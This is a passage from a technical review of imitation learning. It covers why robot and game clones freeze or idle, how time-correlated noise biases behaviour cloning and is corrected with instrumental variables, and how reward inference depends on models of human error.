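The amount of training also differed. π0.5 made between 2 and 31 passes over its recordings, depending on the number of demonstrations, and SmolVLA made between 12 and 208. More passes might make a network learn the pause more strongly, but SmolVLA failed to start about as often after 12 passes over 200 demonstrations (19 of 40 attempts) as after 208 passes over 12 demonstrations (22 of 40). The number of passes therefore explains little of the variation within SmolVLA, and the difference from π0.5 remains unexplained.

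How often SmolVLA failed to start depended heavily on the random seed used in training. Four models trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 attempts each. When SmolVLA did start, it took a median of 3.6 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for ACT, and a tenth of its starts took more than 16 seconds.

Failures to start also hid an improvement in SmolVLA's skill. Its overall success rate peaked at 53 per cent with 50 demonstrations and fell to 38 per cent with 200, but among attempts in which the arm started, success rose from 66 to 71 per cent. Cowling did not train SmolVLA on the trimmed recordings, so the lead-in is a likely but untested cause of its failures to start. All the results come from one operator, one task and one arm.

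### Pauses in a game and at traffic lights

Earlier clones froze in the middle of a task as well as at the start. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a network to play Minecraft from about 70,000 hours of online videos. A second network had inferred the players' key presses and mouse movements from the video frames.

The most common human action was to do nothing, at 35 per cent of the total. Players did nothing while waiting for something in the game to finish, between actions, or when they left to get a glass of water. The early clones were idle far more often, in many cases more than 95 per cent of the time.

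If the active stretches keep their length, pauses must become about 35 times as long for the idle share to rise from 35 to 95 per cent. Suppose a player's pauses last 2 seconds on average. At the game's 20 frames a second, the player resumes with probability 2.5 per cent in each idle frame. A clone that resumes with probability 0.07 per cent would be idle 95 per cent of the time, even though its error would be less than 2.5 percentage points and would occur only in idle frames.

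This clone also had a memory of earlier frames. Memory could help a clone judge how long it has waited, but it also lets the clone learn that a player who did nothing in the last frame will probably do nothing in the next.

The same problem occurs in driving, with a demonstrator whose stops are all deliberate. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) cloned a program that drove through a simulated town with full knowledge of the map, the other cars and the pedestrians. The program stopped for good reasons, such as a pedestrian less than 5 metres away. The clone received a camera image, its own speed and a direction such as "turn left".

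Codevilla and colleagues named the resulting failure the inertia problem. A car that is standing still in the recordings is almost always still standing a moment later, so low speed predicts no acceleration. If a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the recorder stores 10 frames a second, the recording has 300 frames without acceleration and one in which the driver pulls away. A clone that ignores the light and never accelerates from a standstill matches the driver in 99.7 per cent of these frames. Once something makes that clone stop, it stays stopped because its speed is zero.

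An episode counted as an inertia failure if the car didn't reach its goal and had stood still, without trying to accelerate, for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose as the training data increased. More hours of driving added many similar frames but fewer new situations, and in most conditions the best clone had learned from only 10 of the 100 available hours. The clone was trained to minimise absolute error, which favours the most common behaviour when a standing car has no clear reason to move.

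Codevilla and colleagues also trained the clone to predict its speed from the image, so that it would rely less on its speed reading. The image shows the reasons for stopping and starting, such as traffic lights and free road. In a new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 per cent without traffic and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, although some cars still failed to restart.

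*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) reports that selecting the inputs that cause changes in speed cut inertia by more than 75 per cent. It also notes that a car that accelerates more readily is more likely to collide.

### Removing idle steps

The easiest remedy is to delete idle steps before training, as Cowling did with the lead-in. Deleting all of them is riskier, because a driving clone, for example, needs frames of cars standing at red lights to learn to wait there. The lead-in in Cowling's recordings has no such use, because neither the scene nor the task gives the arm a reason to wait.

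Other robotics groups have used filters for the same purpose. Cowling reports that OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, froze in tests until its developers removed near-zero actions from the training data. The published code for π0.5 and related models drops idle steps from DROID, a large collection of robot recordings.

Baker and colleagues compared several ways of filtering idle frames out of Minecraft demonstrations. One filter removed every idle frame, another removed only runs of three or more, and a third removed only runs of 21 or more. Filtering generally helped, and the clone crafted each item they tracked more often. Removing runs of three or more worked slightly better than the other two filters. By then, they had trained their largest models with every idle frame removed, and they lacked the computing power to retrain them.

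A clone can idle even if a filter removes every idle action from its training data. One version of the Minecraft clone chose each key separately. Suppose that players in some situation press "forward" and "attack" together half the time, and "left" and "drop" together the other half. Each of the four keys is then down half the time, so a clone that treats them as independent presses none of them with probability 1/16, even though the players always pressed two. Baker and colleagues found that the version that chose keys separately idled often after training on data with no idle actions. A version that chose most keys jointly idled far less.

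*CrafterDojo* (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2025) used almost the opposite filter for Crafter, a simpler two-dimensional survival game. Its demonstrators were two trained programs that did nothing in about half of all time steps. The filter removed idle stretches shorter than 20 steps and everything the programs did while asleep in the game, but kept the longer waking pauses. This reduced the idle share to 3 per cent.

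They kept the long pauses because some looked purposeful. During one, the player stands behind a stone that blocks a skeleton's arrows. A human Minecraft player who does nothing for a long time may have left the room, but a program trained to survive does not take such breaks. The length of a pause is therefore a poor guide to its purpose unless we know something about the demonstrator.

This filter raised the clone's score only slightly, from 95.48 to 97.68 out of 100. The score combines success rates on 22 achievements, and each figure comes from 100 test episodes. Park and colleagues' view that removing every idle step would harm strategic waiting is plausible, but the comparison did not test it because it did not include a clone trained that way.

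The unfiltered clone's high score shows that it clearly did not freeze, even though half of its training steps were idle, a larger share than in Minecraft. This is probably because the state changes while the player waits in Crafter. Sleep restores the player's energy and enemies move, so the clone's observations soon change. The total share of idle steps matters less than whether those observations indicate when to stop waiting.

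In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) studied nine simulated tasks for a pair of robot arms, such as putting a glass on a rack, with 214 to 616 human demonstrations for each. People often slowed down or paused before a delicate grasp or insertion, and the clones got stuck at those points. The main clone idled in 84.9 per cent of its failed episodes. This is an upper limit on the share of failures that idling caused, because an episode can contain idling and fail for another reason.

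Chen and colleagues then removed very small actions from the training data and had the clone execute 40 steps from each chunk instead of 20. Idling fell to 3.5 per cent of failed episodes, but overall success often fell too, even after extensive tuning. They suggest that many of the deleted actions were fine adjustments the task needed. Executing more steps per chunk could also have lowered success, because it makes the clone slower to react to what it sees. They made both changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in success came from the filter.

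### Moving a robot that has stopped

Chen and colleagues preferred to leave the pauses in the data and intervene when the robot gets stuck. They first checked whether a stuck clone was switching rapidly between conflicting actions or repeating the same one. Its predicted actions varied about one-sixth as much in idle states as elsewhere, so it was repeating one ineffective action, as expected if each step returned it to nearly the same state.

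Their method watches for a period in which the joints hardly move. It then sends the arms part of the way back towards their initial position:

new target = 0.6 × current joint positions + 0.4 × initial joint positions.

From the new position, the clone sees a different picture and may choose a different action. The method needs no further training or human help.

Over 1,000 trials per task, disturbing the arms only when they were stuck raised success by an average of 4.4 percentage points, and by almost 10 points in a task of putting fruit in a bowl. It helped less with insertions, where a small movement often could not correct the objects' positions. Adding random noise to the actions worked less well than this targeted disturbance. The method also raised the success of a clone that generates its actions by removing noise, from 46.7 to 56.7 per cent on one task and from 58.3 to 63.3 per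 cent on another.

The gain was larger on a real three-fingered robot hand that had to insert a connector into a socket. Lifting the arm by 5 centimetres after each detected pause raised the rate of full success by 15 to 35 percentage points, depending on the connector, though each figure comes from only 20 trials.

This robot hand learned from a million simulated demonstrations by a trained program. None of them contained pauses, yet the hand idled in 90 per cent of its failed episodes. Chen and colleagues attribute the idling to differences between the simulation and the real world, and to details that the robot could not observe. Covariate shift can therefore freeze a clone even when the demonstrations contain no pauses, and filtering the demonstrations could not have prevented it here.

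The formula for the simulated arms would not have made Cowling's robot move. If an arm has never left its initial position, its current and initial joint positions are equal, so the formula keeps it where it is. Such an arm needs a movement in some other direction, like the lift that Chen and colleagues used on the real robot.

### Holding still when there is no task

Robots can also fail by moving when they should stay still. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (October 2026), Jang, Choi and colleagues tested whether vision-language-action models stay still when they have no task. They placed six fine-tuned models in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks and gave them an empty instruction. Every model moved in all of its 200 episodes, and five of them completed a task in 30.5 to 94 per cent of episodes.

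SmolVLA and π0.5 were both among the six. SmolVLA had failed to start in almost half of Cowling's attempts, but here it moved in all 200 episodes and touched the stove first in 198 of them. The two versions had learned from different recordings, so the model alone does not determine whether it freezes.

Jang and colleagues trace the problem to how developers make the training data. Each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the robot has completed the task, and some developers also delete the steps in which the robot doesn't move. The data therefore contains no examples of a robot holding still because it has nothing to do.

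The experiment did not compare models trained with and without idle steps, so it doesn't show that deleting those steps caused the behaviour. Keeping an idle lead-in would probably not have helped, because its frames come with an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and would teach the robot to wait after receiving a task. The training data lacks recordings of a robot waiting without a task.

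Attempts to make the models stay still when given no task had mixed results. Adding the words "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction did not stop any of the six models from moving. A separate check compared each model's first action chunk with the chunk it produced for an empty instruction, and kept the arm still if the two were nearly equal. This worked well for five of the models, but for π0.5 it let through some meaningless instructions and blocked 22 per cent of genuine ones.

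Jang and colleagues also fine-tuned another model, GR00T N1.7, with examples of holding still. In 15 per cent of the training samples, they replaced the instruction with an empty, vague or meaningless one and set the target to no arm movement. Models trained this way with three random seeds completed no task in 1,800 episodes with such instructions, and still followed real instructions about as well as a model trained without the replacements.

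Keeping the arm in place was harder. Jang and colleagues counted an episode as still if the arm touched nothing and stayed within 5 centimetres of where it began. Depending on the instruction, 87.5 to 100 per cent of episodes were still with one seed, but 1 to 57 per cent were with another. The models output very small movements that added up over 300 steps.

The training also did not cover impossible requests that sounded like tasks. When the instruction named an object that was not in the kitchen, all three models moved in every episode and completed some other task in 66 to 70 per cent of them.

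## Noise that persists over time and misleads the clone

A clone trained on squared error learns the average recorded action in each state. Random disturbances to the actions cancel out in that average if each lasts only one step. Time-correlated noise doesn't cancel, because a disturbance that lasts several steps changes both the state and the action recorded in it.

### A drone in the wind

Suppose a pilot tries to keep a drone above a line on the ground. Let s be its distance to the right of the line in metres, and a its movement to the right over the next second, so that its next position is s + a. The pilot tries to halve the distance every second, which means an intended movement of −0.5s. The wind adds to this, and the recorder logs the movement that results:

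aₜ = −0.5sₜ + uₜ + uₜ₋₁.

Here uₜ is a gust that begins at step t and pushes the drone for two seconds. The gusts are independent of one another, with mean 0 and variance 1. This is a linear case of the model in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022).

The gust uₜ₋₁ affects the recorded action aₜ in two ways. It is still pushing the drone at step t, and it pushed the drone one step earlier, which changed the position the pilot now responds to. In a causal graph, where arrows run from causes to effects, these paths are uₜ₋₁ → aₜ and uₜ₋₁ → aₜ₋₁ → sₜ → aₜ. The gust is a confounder, an unrecorded common cause of two recorded quantities, the state sₜ and the action aₜ.

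A drone far to the right is therefore likely to be in a gust that is still pushing it right. At 4 metres, the pilot intends to move 2 metres back, but the remaining gust cancels 1 metre of that on average. The clone learns a = −0.25s, which is half the pilot's correction. In the long run, the position has a variance of 4, and its covariance with the action is −0.5 × 4 + 1 = −1, where the 1 comes from the gust affecting both. The regression slope is the covariance divided by the variance, or −0.25. If each gust lasted only one second, it would add nothing to the covariance, and the clone would learn the correct slope of −0.5.

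More recordings would only make the estimate of −0.25 more precise. Testing the clone on unused recordings would not reveal the error either. Its mean squared error there is 1.75, compared with 2 for the pilot's own rule, because the drone's position contains information about the wind. In flight, however, the clone's weaker correction leaves the drone further from the line. The variance of its position in the same wind is 8, twice the pilot's.

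Logging the position of the pilot's control stick would remove the problem, because the recorded action would then exclude the wind's effect. But many recordings contain only the action that took effect. Swamy and colleagues give the example of software that assists a person by altering their commands.

### Earlier positions as instruments

Swamy and colleagues want the clone to learn what the pilot would do on average if someone placed the drone at a given position. This differs from the average action recorded when the wind has helped carry the drone there. Asking the pilot what to do at each recorded position would give the right answer, but the pilot is often unavailable.

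They instead use an instrumental variable, a tool from econometrics. An instrument is a recorded quantity that varies independently of the confounder and can therefore separate the pilot's response from the wind. The drone's previous position, sₜ₋₁, meets the three conditions for an instrument:

- It is independent of the gusts in aₜ, which both began after the drone reached sₜ₋₁.
- It affects the current position.
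- It affects the current action only through the current position.

The third condition fails if the pilot also reacts to where the drone was a moment ago, as human operators may.

When all the relationships are linear, the remedy is a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts the current position from the previous one, which gives 0.75sₜ₋₁ in this example. The second stage regresses the recorded action on that prediction instead of on the actual position. If the drone was at 4 metres, its next position and next recorded movement average 3 metres and −1.5 metres. The slope is −1.5/3 = −0.5, which is the pilot's true correction. The gusts in the recorded action average out because they are unrelated to the previous position.

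### DoubIL and ResiduIL

With a nonlinear policy, the action at the average position can differ from the average action, so predicting the average position is not enough. Swamy and colleagues propose two algorithms for this case. DoubIL needs a simulator and works in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary clone on the recordings. Its corrections are biased, but it correctly predicts the spread of movements from each position, wind included.
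2. From each recorded position, use the clone and the simulator to generate several possible next positions.
3. Train a second policy so that its average action over these simulated positions matches the action recorded at the next step.

The simulation draws new wind, so the simulated positions share no gust with the recorded action. The averaging in the third step is essential, because a policy trained to match the recorded action at each simulated position separately would learn a correction of only 0.28 in the drone example. The paper's short pseudocode omits the averaging, but its experiments averaged over four or eight simulated states.

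ResiduIL needs only the recordings. It trains a policy π against a second function f, which tries to predict the policy's error from the previous state:

min over π, max over f: E[2(aₜ − π(sₜ))f(sₜ₋₁) − f(sₜ₋₁)²].

For any policy, the best f is the policy's average error given the previous state. The policy therefore does best when the previous state doesn't help to predict its error. For the ordinary drone clone, the previous state does help. After a position of 4 metres, the clone predicts an average movement of −0.75 metres, while the recorded average is −1.5 metres. With the correct slope of −0.5, the average error is zero.

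Swamy and colleagues tested both algorithms on a simulated moon lander and two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. The demonstrators were trained programs whose actions included fresh random noise plus the noise from the previous step. On the lander, both algorithms matched the demonstrator's intended actions more closely than behaviour cloning did, especially with few demonstrations. On the walking robots, they clearly outperformed behaviour cloning and, given enough data, nearly matched the demonstrator's return. The noise had exactly the form the algorithms assume, so these results don't show how well they would perform in real wind.

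Comparing the two policies can also test for confounding. With enough data, the ordinary clone's action minus the corrected policy's action equals the average lingering noise in that state, which is 0.25s for the drone. A large difference suggests time-correlated noise and indicates where it is strongest. Swamy and colleagues suggest such noise may also contribute to the inertia problem in driving, but they did not test a driving clone.

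### Choosing how far back to go

The previous position, sₜ₋₁, stops being a valid instrument if the noise lasts longer. If each gust pushes the drone for three seconds, the ordinary clone learns a correction of 0.16. Using sₜ₋₁ as the instrument raises this to only 0.34, because one of the gusts in aₜ had already affected sₜ₋₁. Using the position two steps back, sₜ₋₂, gives the correct 0.5.

Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) observed this failure in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*. Both DoubIL and ResiduIL did much worse when each disturbance affected three consecutive actions instead of two. Zeng and colleagues therefore propose a test to find a valid past state. For each candidate, they fit a policy whose error averages zero whatever the candidate's value. They then check whether the error is fully independent of the candidate, for example whether its spread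 stays the same as the candidate's value changes.

This test can't work if all the relationships are linear and all the noise is normally distributed, because uncorrelated quantities are then also independent and invalid candidates pass too. In the drone example with normally distributed three-second gusts, the test would accept sₜ₋₁ and the wrong correction of 0.34.

In nonlinear simulated tasks, Zeng and colleagues identified the valid past state in over 80 per cent of cases once they had enough demonstrations, even with normally distributed noise. Policies trained with the chosen state outperformed behaviour cloning, DoubIL and ResiduIL. These policies also did better in tasks without confounding, so at least part of their advantage comes from something other than correcting for it.

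Always choosing a state from long ago would avoid the bias but require far more data. With two-second gusts, the correlation between the drone's current and earlier positions is 0.75 one step back and halves with each further step. Each halving quadruples the number of recordings needed for the same precision, so going back ten steps instead of one would require about 260,000 times as many recordings.

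### What the demonstrator knows and the clone does not

Demonstrators respond on purpose to some influences that the data set doesn't record. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline ticket prices. An expert sets the profit margin according to seasonal demand, which the data set leaves out. Fluctuating operating costs, which the expert doesn't know when setting the margin, then change the final price. A clone should respond to the season as the expert did but shouldn't copy the effect of the costs.

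The history of past prices and profits contains clues about the season, so the clone needs to use it. But recent history also contains clues about the current costs, and an ordinary clone would learn to copy their effect. Shao and colleagues resolve this conflict with two assumptions. The noise in the recorded action must be additive, as in the drone example, and it must be independent of the noise k steps earlier. The history up to k steps ago, written hₜ₋ₖ, can then serve as the instrument. The learned policy π uses the full history hₜ and must satisfy

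E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0.

The DML-IL algorithm first learns a model that generates the most recent k steps from the older history. It then trains the policy on the generated histories.

Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on simulated ticket pricing and three simulated walking robots, with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps for each task. The robots had to match a changing target speed that the demonstrator could see but the recordings omitted. DML-IL earned the highest reward on every task. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but couldn't infer the season or the target speed. Behaviour cloning did little better than random actions in ticket pricing, and giving it the history did not help. For the robot tasks, Shao and colleagues scaled the recorded positions by the target speed so that the history would reveal it, and real recordings may contain weaker clues.

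DML-IL's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. In ticket pricing, when the noise lasted 20 steps, DML-IL did about as well as ResiduIL because the older history revealed little about the current season.

Shao and colleagues also tested what happens if the user sets k too low. In the table, the noise actually lasted 10 steps. A reward of 1 matches the demonstrator without noise, and 0 matches random actions.

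| Value of k given to DML-IL | Reward, HalfCheetah | Reward, ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

A small underestimate did little harm on HalfCheetah, but performance fell by half between k = 6 and k = 5. The decline in ticket pricing was steadier and began sooner. Users generally can't confirm the right value of k from the recordings, so they have to choose it from their knowledge of the task. In the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) suggests that future methods could test longer and longer gaps until they find a suitable instrument, though Zeng and colleagues' result shows that such tests don't always work.

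### When the noise never ends or is not additive

If the noise stays correlated throughout a recording, no earlier state is independent of it. Suppose the wind pushes the drone at c metres per second, where c is constant within each recording but differs between recordings. The drone settles 2c metres from the line, where the pilot's correction cancels the wind, and stops moving. After that, the recordings pair every position with a movement of zero, so the clone learns not to correct. The two-stage regression gives the same result because the drone's earlier positions are also 2c metres from the line.

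The method can also fail when the noise lasts only two steps but isn't additive. Suppose a gust multiplies the pilot's correction by 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, for two seconds. Starting from 4 metres, the drone moves to 3 metres in the first case and to 1 metre in the second. Its next movement is −0.75 metres in both cases. The average position is 2 metres, so the two-stage regression gives a correction of 0.75/2 = 0.375 for this step, but the pilot's true correction is 0.5.

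Without the assumption of additive noise, or another in its place, the recordings generally can't determine the demonstrator's policy and at best give a range for it. Shao and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for wind and operating costs, but not for much of healthcare. A second illness, for example, may change how a doctor responds to a symptom instead of adding a fixed amount to the treatment.

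### Leaving out a misleading sensor

Another remedy is to remove the inputs that carry the confounding. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) do this in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, using a causal graph that the user supplies. They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross a maze in unrecorded wind. The demonstrator knew which way the robot was facing, but the clone had only a compass that the wind disturbed. The wind's distribution changed between the demonstrations and the test.

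Behaviour cloning with the compass never reached the goal. Without the compass, and with a short history of other readings, it succeeded in 77.9 per cent of attempts in a medium maze and 39.8 per cent in a large one. The demonstrator succeeded in 87.6 per cent of attempts in the medium maze and 55.9 per cent in the large one.

For three other imitation methods, Tagor and colleagues also measured performance in the original wind. The versions with the compass did about as well as those without it, and failed only when the wind changed. Testing a clone in the conditions of its demonstrations can therefore miss this problem.

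This remedy requires a correct causal graph and enough useful inputs after the misleading ones are removed. It would not help the drone clone, because its only input is the position that the wind has disturbed.

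## What reward inference concludes from random behaviour

If a demonstrator goes 90 per cent of the time and waits 10 per cent, a clone only has to copy those frequencies, but an IRL method has to use them to infer the values of going and waiting. The Boltzmann-rational model does this with a single formula that treats the way people err as information about what they want.

### From frequencies to values

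Dividing the Boltzmann-rational probability of action a, which is proportional to exp(βQ(a)), by that of action b gives

P(a)/P(b) = exp(β(Q(a) − Q(b))),

and taking logarithms gives

Q(a) − Q(b) = log(P(a)/P(b))/β.

The gap in value is therefore the log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) divided by β. A 90 to 10 split has log odds of ln 9 = 2.20, so the gap is 2.20 if β is 1 and 0.22 if β is 10. Both values of β fit the recording equally well, because the probabilities depend only on β times the gap. The recording therefore can't distinguish a careful person with a slight preference from a careless person with a strong one.

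Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, write the estimate for any number of actions as

R(a) = (1/β)(log p(a) − average of log p over all actions) + constant,

where p(a) is the recorded frequency of action a. The constant is a convention, since adding the same amount to every reward changes no choice. The formula works only once every action has occurred, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and it is imprecise for rare actions. In 100 choices, a 90 to 10 split gives log odds of 2.20 with a standard error of 0.33, while a 99 to 1 split gives 4.60 with a standard error of about 1.

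In a task with many steps, Q includes everything that follows the action, so a gap in Q is not yet a gap in reward. With β = 1, rearranging the soft Bellman equations gives

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

Any function V yields a reward that produces the same policy, so many rewards are consistent with one policy in one environment. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that demonstrations of the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine that reward up to a constant. Each discount factor gives its own version of the equation with the same r on the left, and few choices of V satisfy both.

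### What mistakes reveal

A demonstrator who never errs reveals which action is best but not by how much. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove this in *Human irrationality* with a choice between an action worth 0 and an action worth θ, a whole number from 1 to some maximum. A perfectly rational person always takes the action worth θ, so their behaviour contains no information about θ. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ. With β = 1, this probability is 73 per cent for θ = 1, 88 per cent for θ = 2 and 95 per cent for θ = 3.

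The proof assumes that the learner knows these probabilities exactly, but a recording gives only estimates of them. With β = 1, the person takes the worse action about once in 8,100 choices if θ is 9 and about once in 22,000 if θ is 10. Distinguishing these cases requires tens of thousands of choices.

Too much noise also makes the size of a gap harder to estimate. Suppose the learner knows β and sees 10,000 choices between two actions. The standard error of the estimated gap is about 10 per cent of the true gap if the person picks the worse action 45 per cent of the time, about 4.6 per cent if they pick it once in a thousand choices, and about 1.5 per cent if they pick it 8 per cent of the time, which is close to the most informative rate.

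Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the contrast to demonstrators who are still learning the task. They first assume only that the demonstrator's average loss per step shrinks towards zero. A demonstrator who always takes the same action meets this assumption whether that action is worth 1 and the others 0, or all actions are worth the same. So no method can recover the sizes of the rewards in general, although guessing that the best action is the one the demonstrator last took works well. If the demonstrator is instead Boltzmann-rational, with estimates that converge on the true values, the frequency formula recovers the sizes too. They bound the formula's error, and the bound gets worse as the rarest action gets rarer.

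### Slips that ignore the consequences

The frequency of mistakes shows how bad each one is only if worse mistakes are rarer. Suppose someone steering a robot has four buttons, and presses the right one 80 per cent of the time and picks one of the four at random otherwise. They then press the right button 85 per cent of the time and each wrong button 5 per cent. Because the ratio is 17 to 1, a learner that assumes Boltzmann noise with β = 1 infers a loss of ln 17 = 2.83 for every wrong button, however bad each one actually is.

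| Result of the wrong button | True loss | Frequency with Boltzmann noise, β = 1 | Frequency with uniform slips | Loss inferred from the slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short detour | 1 | 25.9% | 5% | 2.83 |
| Scratched paint | 3 | 3.5% | 5% | 2.83 |
| Fall down the stairs | 100 | practically never | 5% | 2.83 |

A planning program that uses the inferred losses would choose a 50 per cent chance of a fall over a guaranteed detour, because it calculates an expected loss of 1.42 for the first and 2.83 for the second. The true expected losses are 50 and 1. The inferred loss also depends on the number of buttons, even when the consequences of a mistake stay the same. With 20 per cent of presses still random, it would be 2.20 for two buttons and 3.71 for ten.

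Uniform slips never change which action is most likely, so the learner still identifies the right button. More generally, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the Boltzmann-rational model can recover the right optimal behaviour under many wrong assumptions about the demonstrator, while a model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates none. Errors appear when the learner has to weigh one bad outcome against another.

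Data from a single set of buttons can't reveal the error, since some set of values fits any frequencies. Choices between pairs allow a check, because a Boltzmann-rational person's log odds add across pairs, which means the odds multiply. If such a person picks A over B 90 per cent of the time and B over C 90 per cent of the time, the odds of picking A over C should be 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8 per cent. Someone who knows the better option but chooses at random a fifth of the time would pick A over C only 90 per cent of the time.

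*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this condition and tests whether trained programs have Boltzmann-rational preferences between objects. It fits a score for each object on three quarters of the data, then measures how often the scores predict which object is more popular in the remaining pairs. This measure tests only the ordering, so a program that made uniform slips could also pass.

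### Watching someone explore

People also deliberately choose worse options to find out how good they are. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) studies a demonstrator who repeatedly picks one of several slot machines with unknown average payouts between 0 and 1. The learner sees which machines the demonstrator picks but not the payouts.

One of the strategies they analyse tries all the machines in turn and drops a machine when its average payout falls too far behind the best. In the standard version, the required margin after n rounds is

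2√(2 ln T / n),

where T is the total number of tries. The margin shrinks as the averages become more reliable. When the demonstrator drops a machine, the learner can infer that the gap in payout is about equal to the margin at that moment. With T = 10,000, dropping a machine after 200 rounds implies a gap of about 0.61, and dropping it after 800 rounds implies about 0.30.

Guo and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of times the demonstrator tried the machine. No other method can do much better, even if it is given the demonstrator's strategy. A demonstrator who explores more earns less but provides more information about the machines' payouts. In simulations with two machines, the squared error fell in inverse proportion to the total payout the demonstrator gave up.

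The learner can infer the sizes of the gaps from exploration only if the exploration depends on the payouts. If a demonstrator tried machines at random for a fixed number of rounds and then stayed with the apparent winner, its random choices would not depend on what the machines paid, so, like uniform slips, they would give no information about those sizes. The learner also has to know the demonstrator's strategy. If it knows the form of the margin but not the constant in front, Guo and colleagues' method can recover only ratios, such as one machine being twice as far behind as another. The scale remains unknown, just as it does when β is unknown.

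### Bias as evidence

Chan and colleagues tested whether other departures from rationality can be informative too. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, each modelled by changing the Bellman equation, the recursion that defines optimal values. Optimistic people, for example, overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and myopic people gave too little weight to the future.

The simulated people acted in 20 randomly generated decision processes, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Every action led to one of two next states. Three states gave rewards, and each reward could be one of four sizes, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The learner was given the type and degree of irrationality and 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour, and it calculated the exact probability of each reward function.

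For seven of the eight types of irrationality, at least one setting led to better reward inference than perfectly rational behaviour, given enough data. The exception was prospect bias, which distorts the size of gains and losses. With 30 steps, a certain degree of optimism worked best, followed by acting as if outcomes were more random than they were, and then Boltzmann noise with β = 10. Many other settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones. The comparison somewhat favours irrationality, because it uses the best of several settings for each type, while rational behaviour has only one.

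Behaviour is informative about the reward if it changes when the reward changes, so a worse demonstrator can be more informative than a better one. In a simulated driving task, a car merged into a lane between two others, and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four weights, so the learner gained only 0.004 nats of information out of a possible ln 4 = 1.39. A worse driver, who planned only three steps ahead, sometimes left the road to overtake when the weight on speed was high. The learner gained 0.70 nats from this driver, about as much as from a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

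These results describe what a learner could achieve if it knew exactly how each person was irrational. All the people were simulated, because experimenters can't choose a real person's biases or observe their true reward.

### When the noise model is wrong

The advantage disappears when the learner has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues had the learner treat every simulated person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, which harmed its inference more than any difference between the types of irrationality did. In some cases, the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour.

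A learner that is confident and wrong can score worse than one that has learned nothing. Chan and colleagues scored each learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower scores are better. A learner that treats all 64 rewards as equally likely scores ln 64 = 4.16, while one that gives the true reward a probability of 0.1 per cent scores 6.91. This can happen when a learner assumes Boltzmann noise but the demonstrator is myopic, and walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The learner then concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

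An approximate model of the demonstrator's irrationality was often good enough. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of irrationality but not its degree still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Confusing two forms of myopia also did less harm than ignoring myopia.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the learner's model of the demonstrator can, in the worst case, greatly distort the inferred reward. For any recording of continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the learner's model in every state, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. Real people are unlikely to depart from the model as this demonstrator does, only at the exact actions in the recording, such as one particular steering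 angle.

Their second result excludes such constructions. It assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters θ, with curvature at least c. The expected squared error in θ is then at most

(2/c) × the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the learner's model,

with the average taken over the states that the demonstrator visits. Under this assumption, a better model of the demonstrator tightens the limit on the error in the reward.

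The bound can guarantee little when people make uniform random slips, because even rare slips make the divergence large if the model treats them as practically impossible. Suppose a person chooses between a safe action and one whose reward is 100 lower, and slips into the worse one 5 per cent of the time. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives that mistake a probability of about exp(−100), so the divergence is about 4.8, even though the model predicts the person's choice correctly 95 per cent of the time.

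Hong and colleagues also collected flights from 10 people playing a moon-landing game. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a clone on these flights and used it as the true human policy. The learner then inferred the position of the landing pad using a series of models that mixed a near-optimal pilot with the clone in different proportions. The more the model resembled the clone, the smaller the error. This is encouraging, but the reward had only one unknown number, and each model in the series was a step directly towards the clone.

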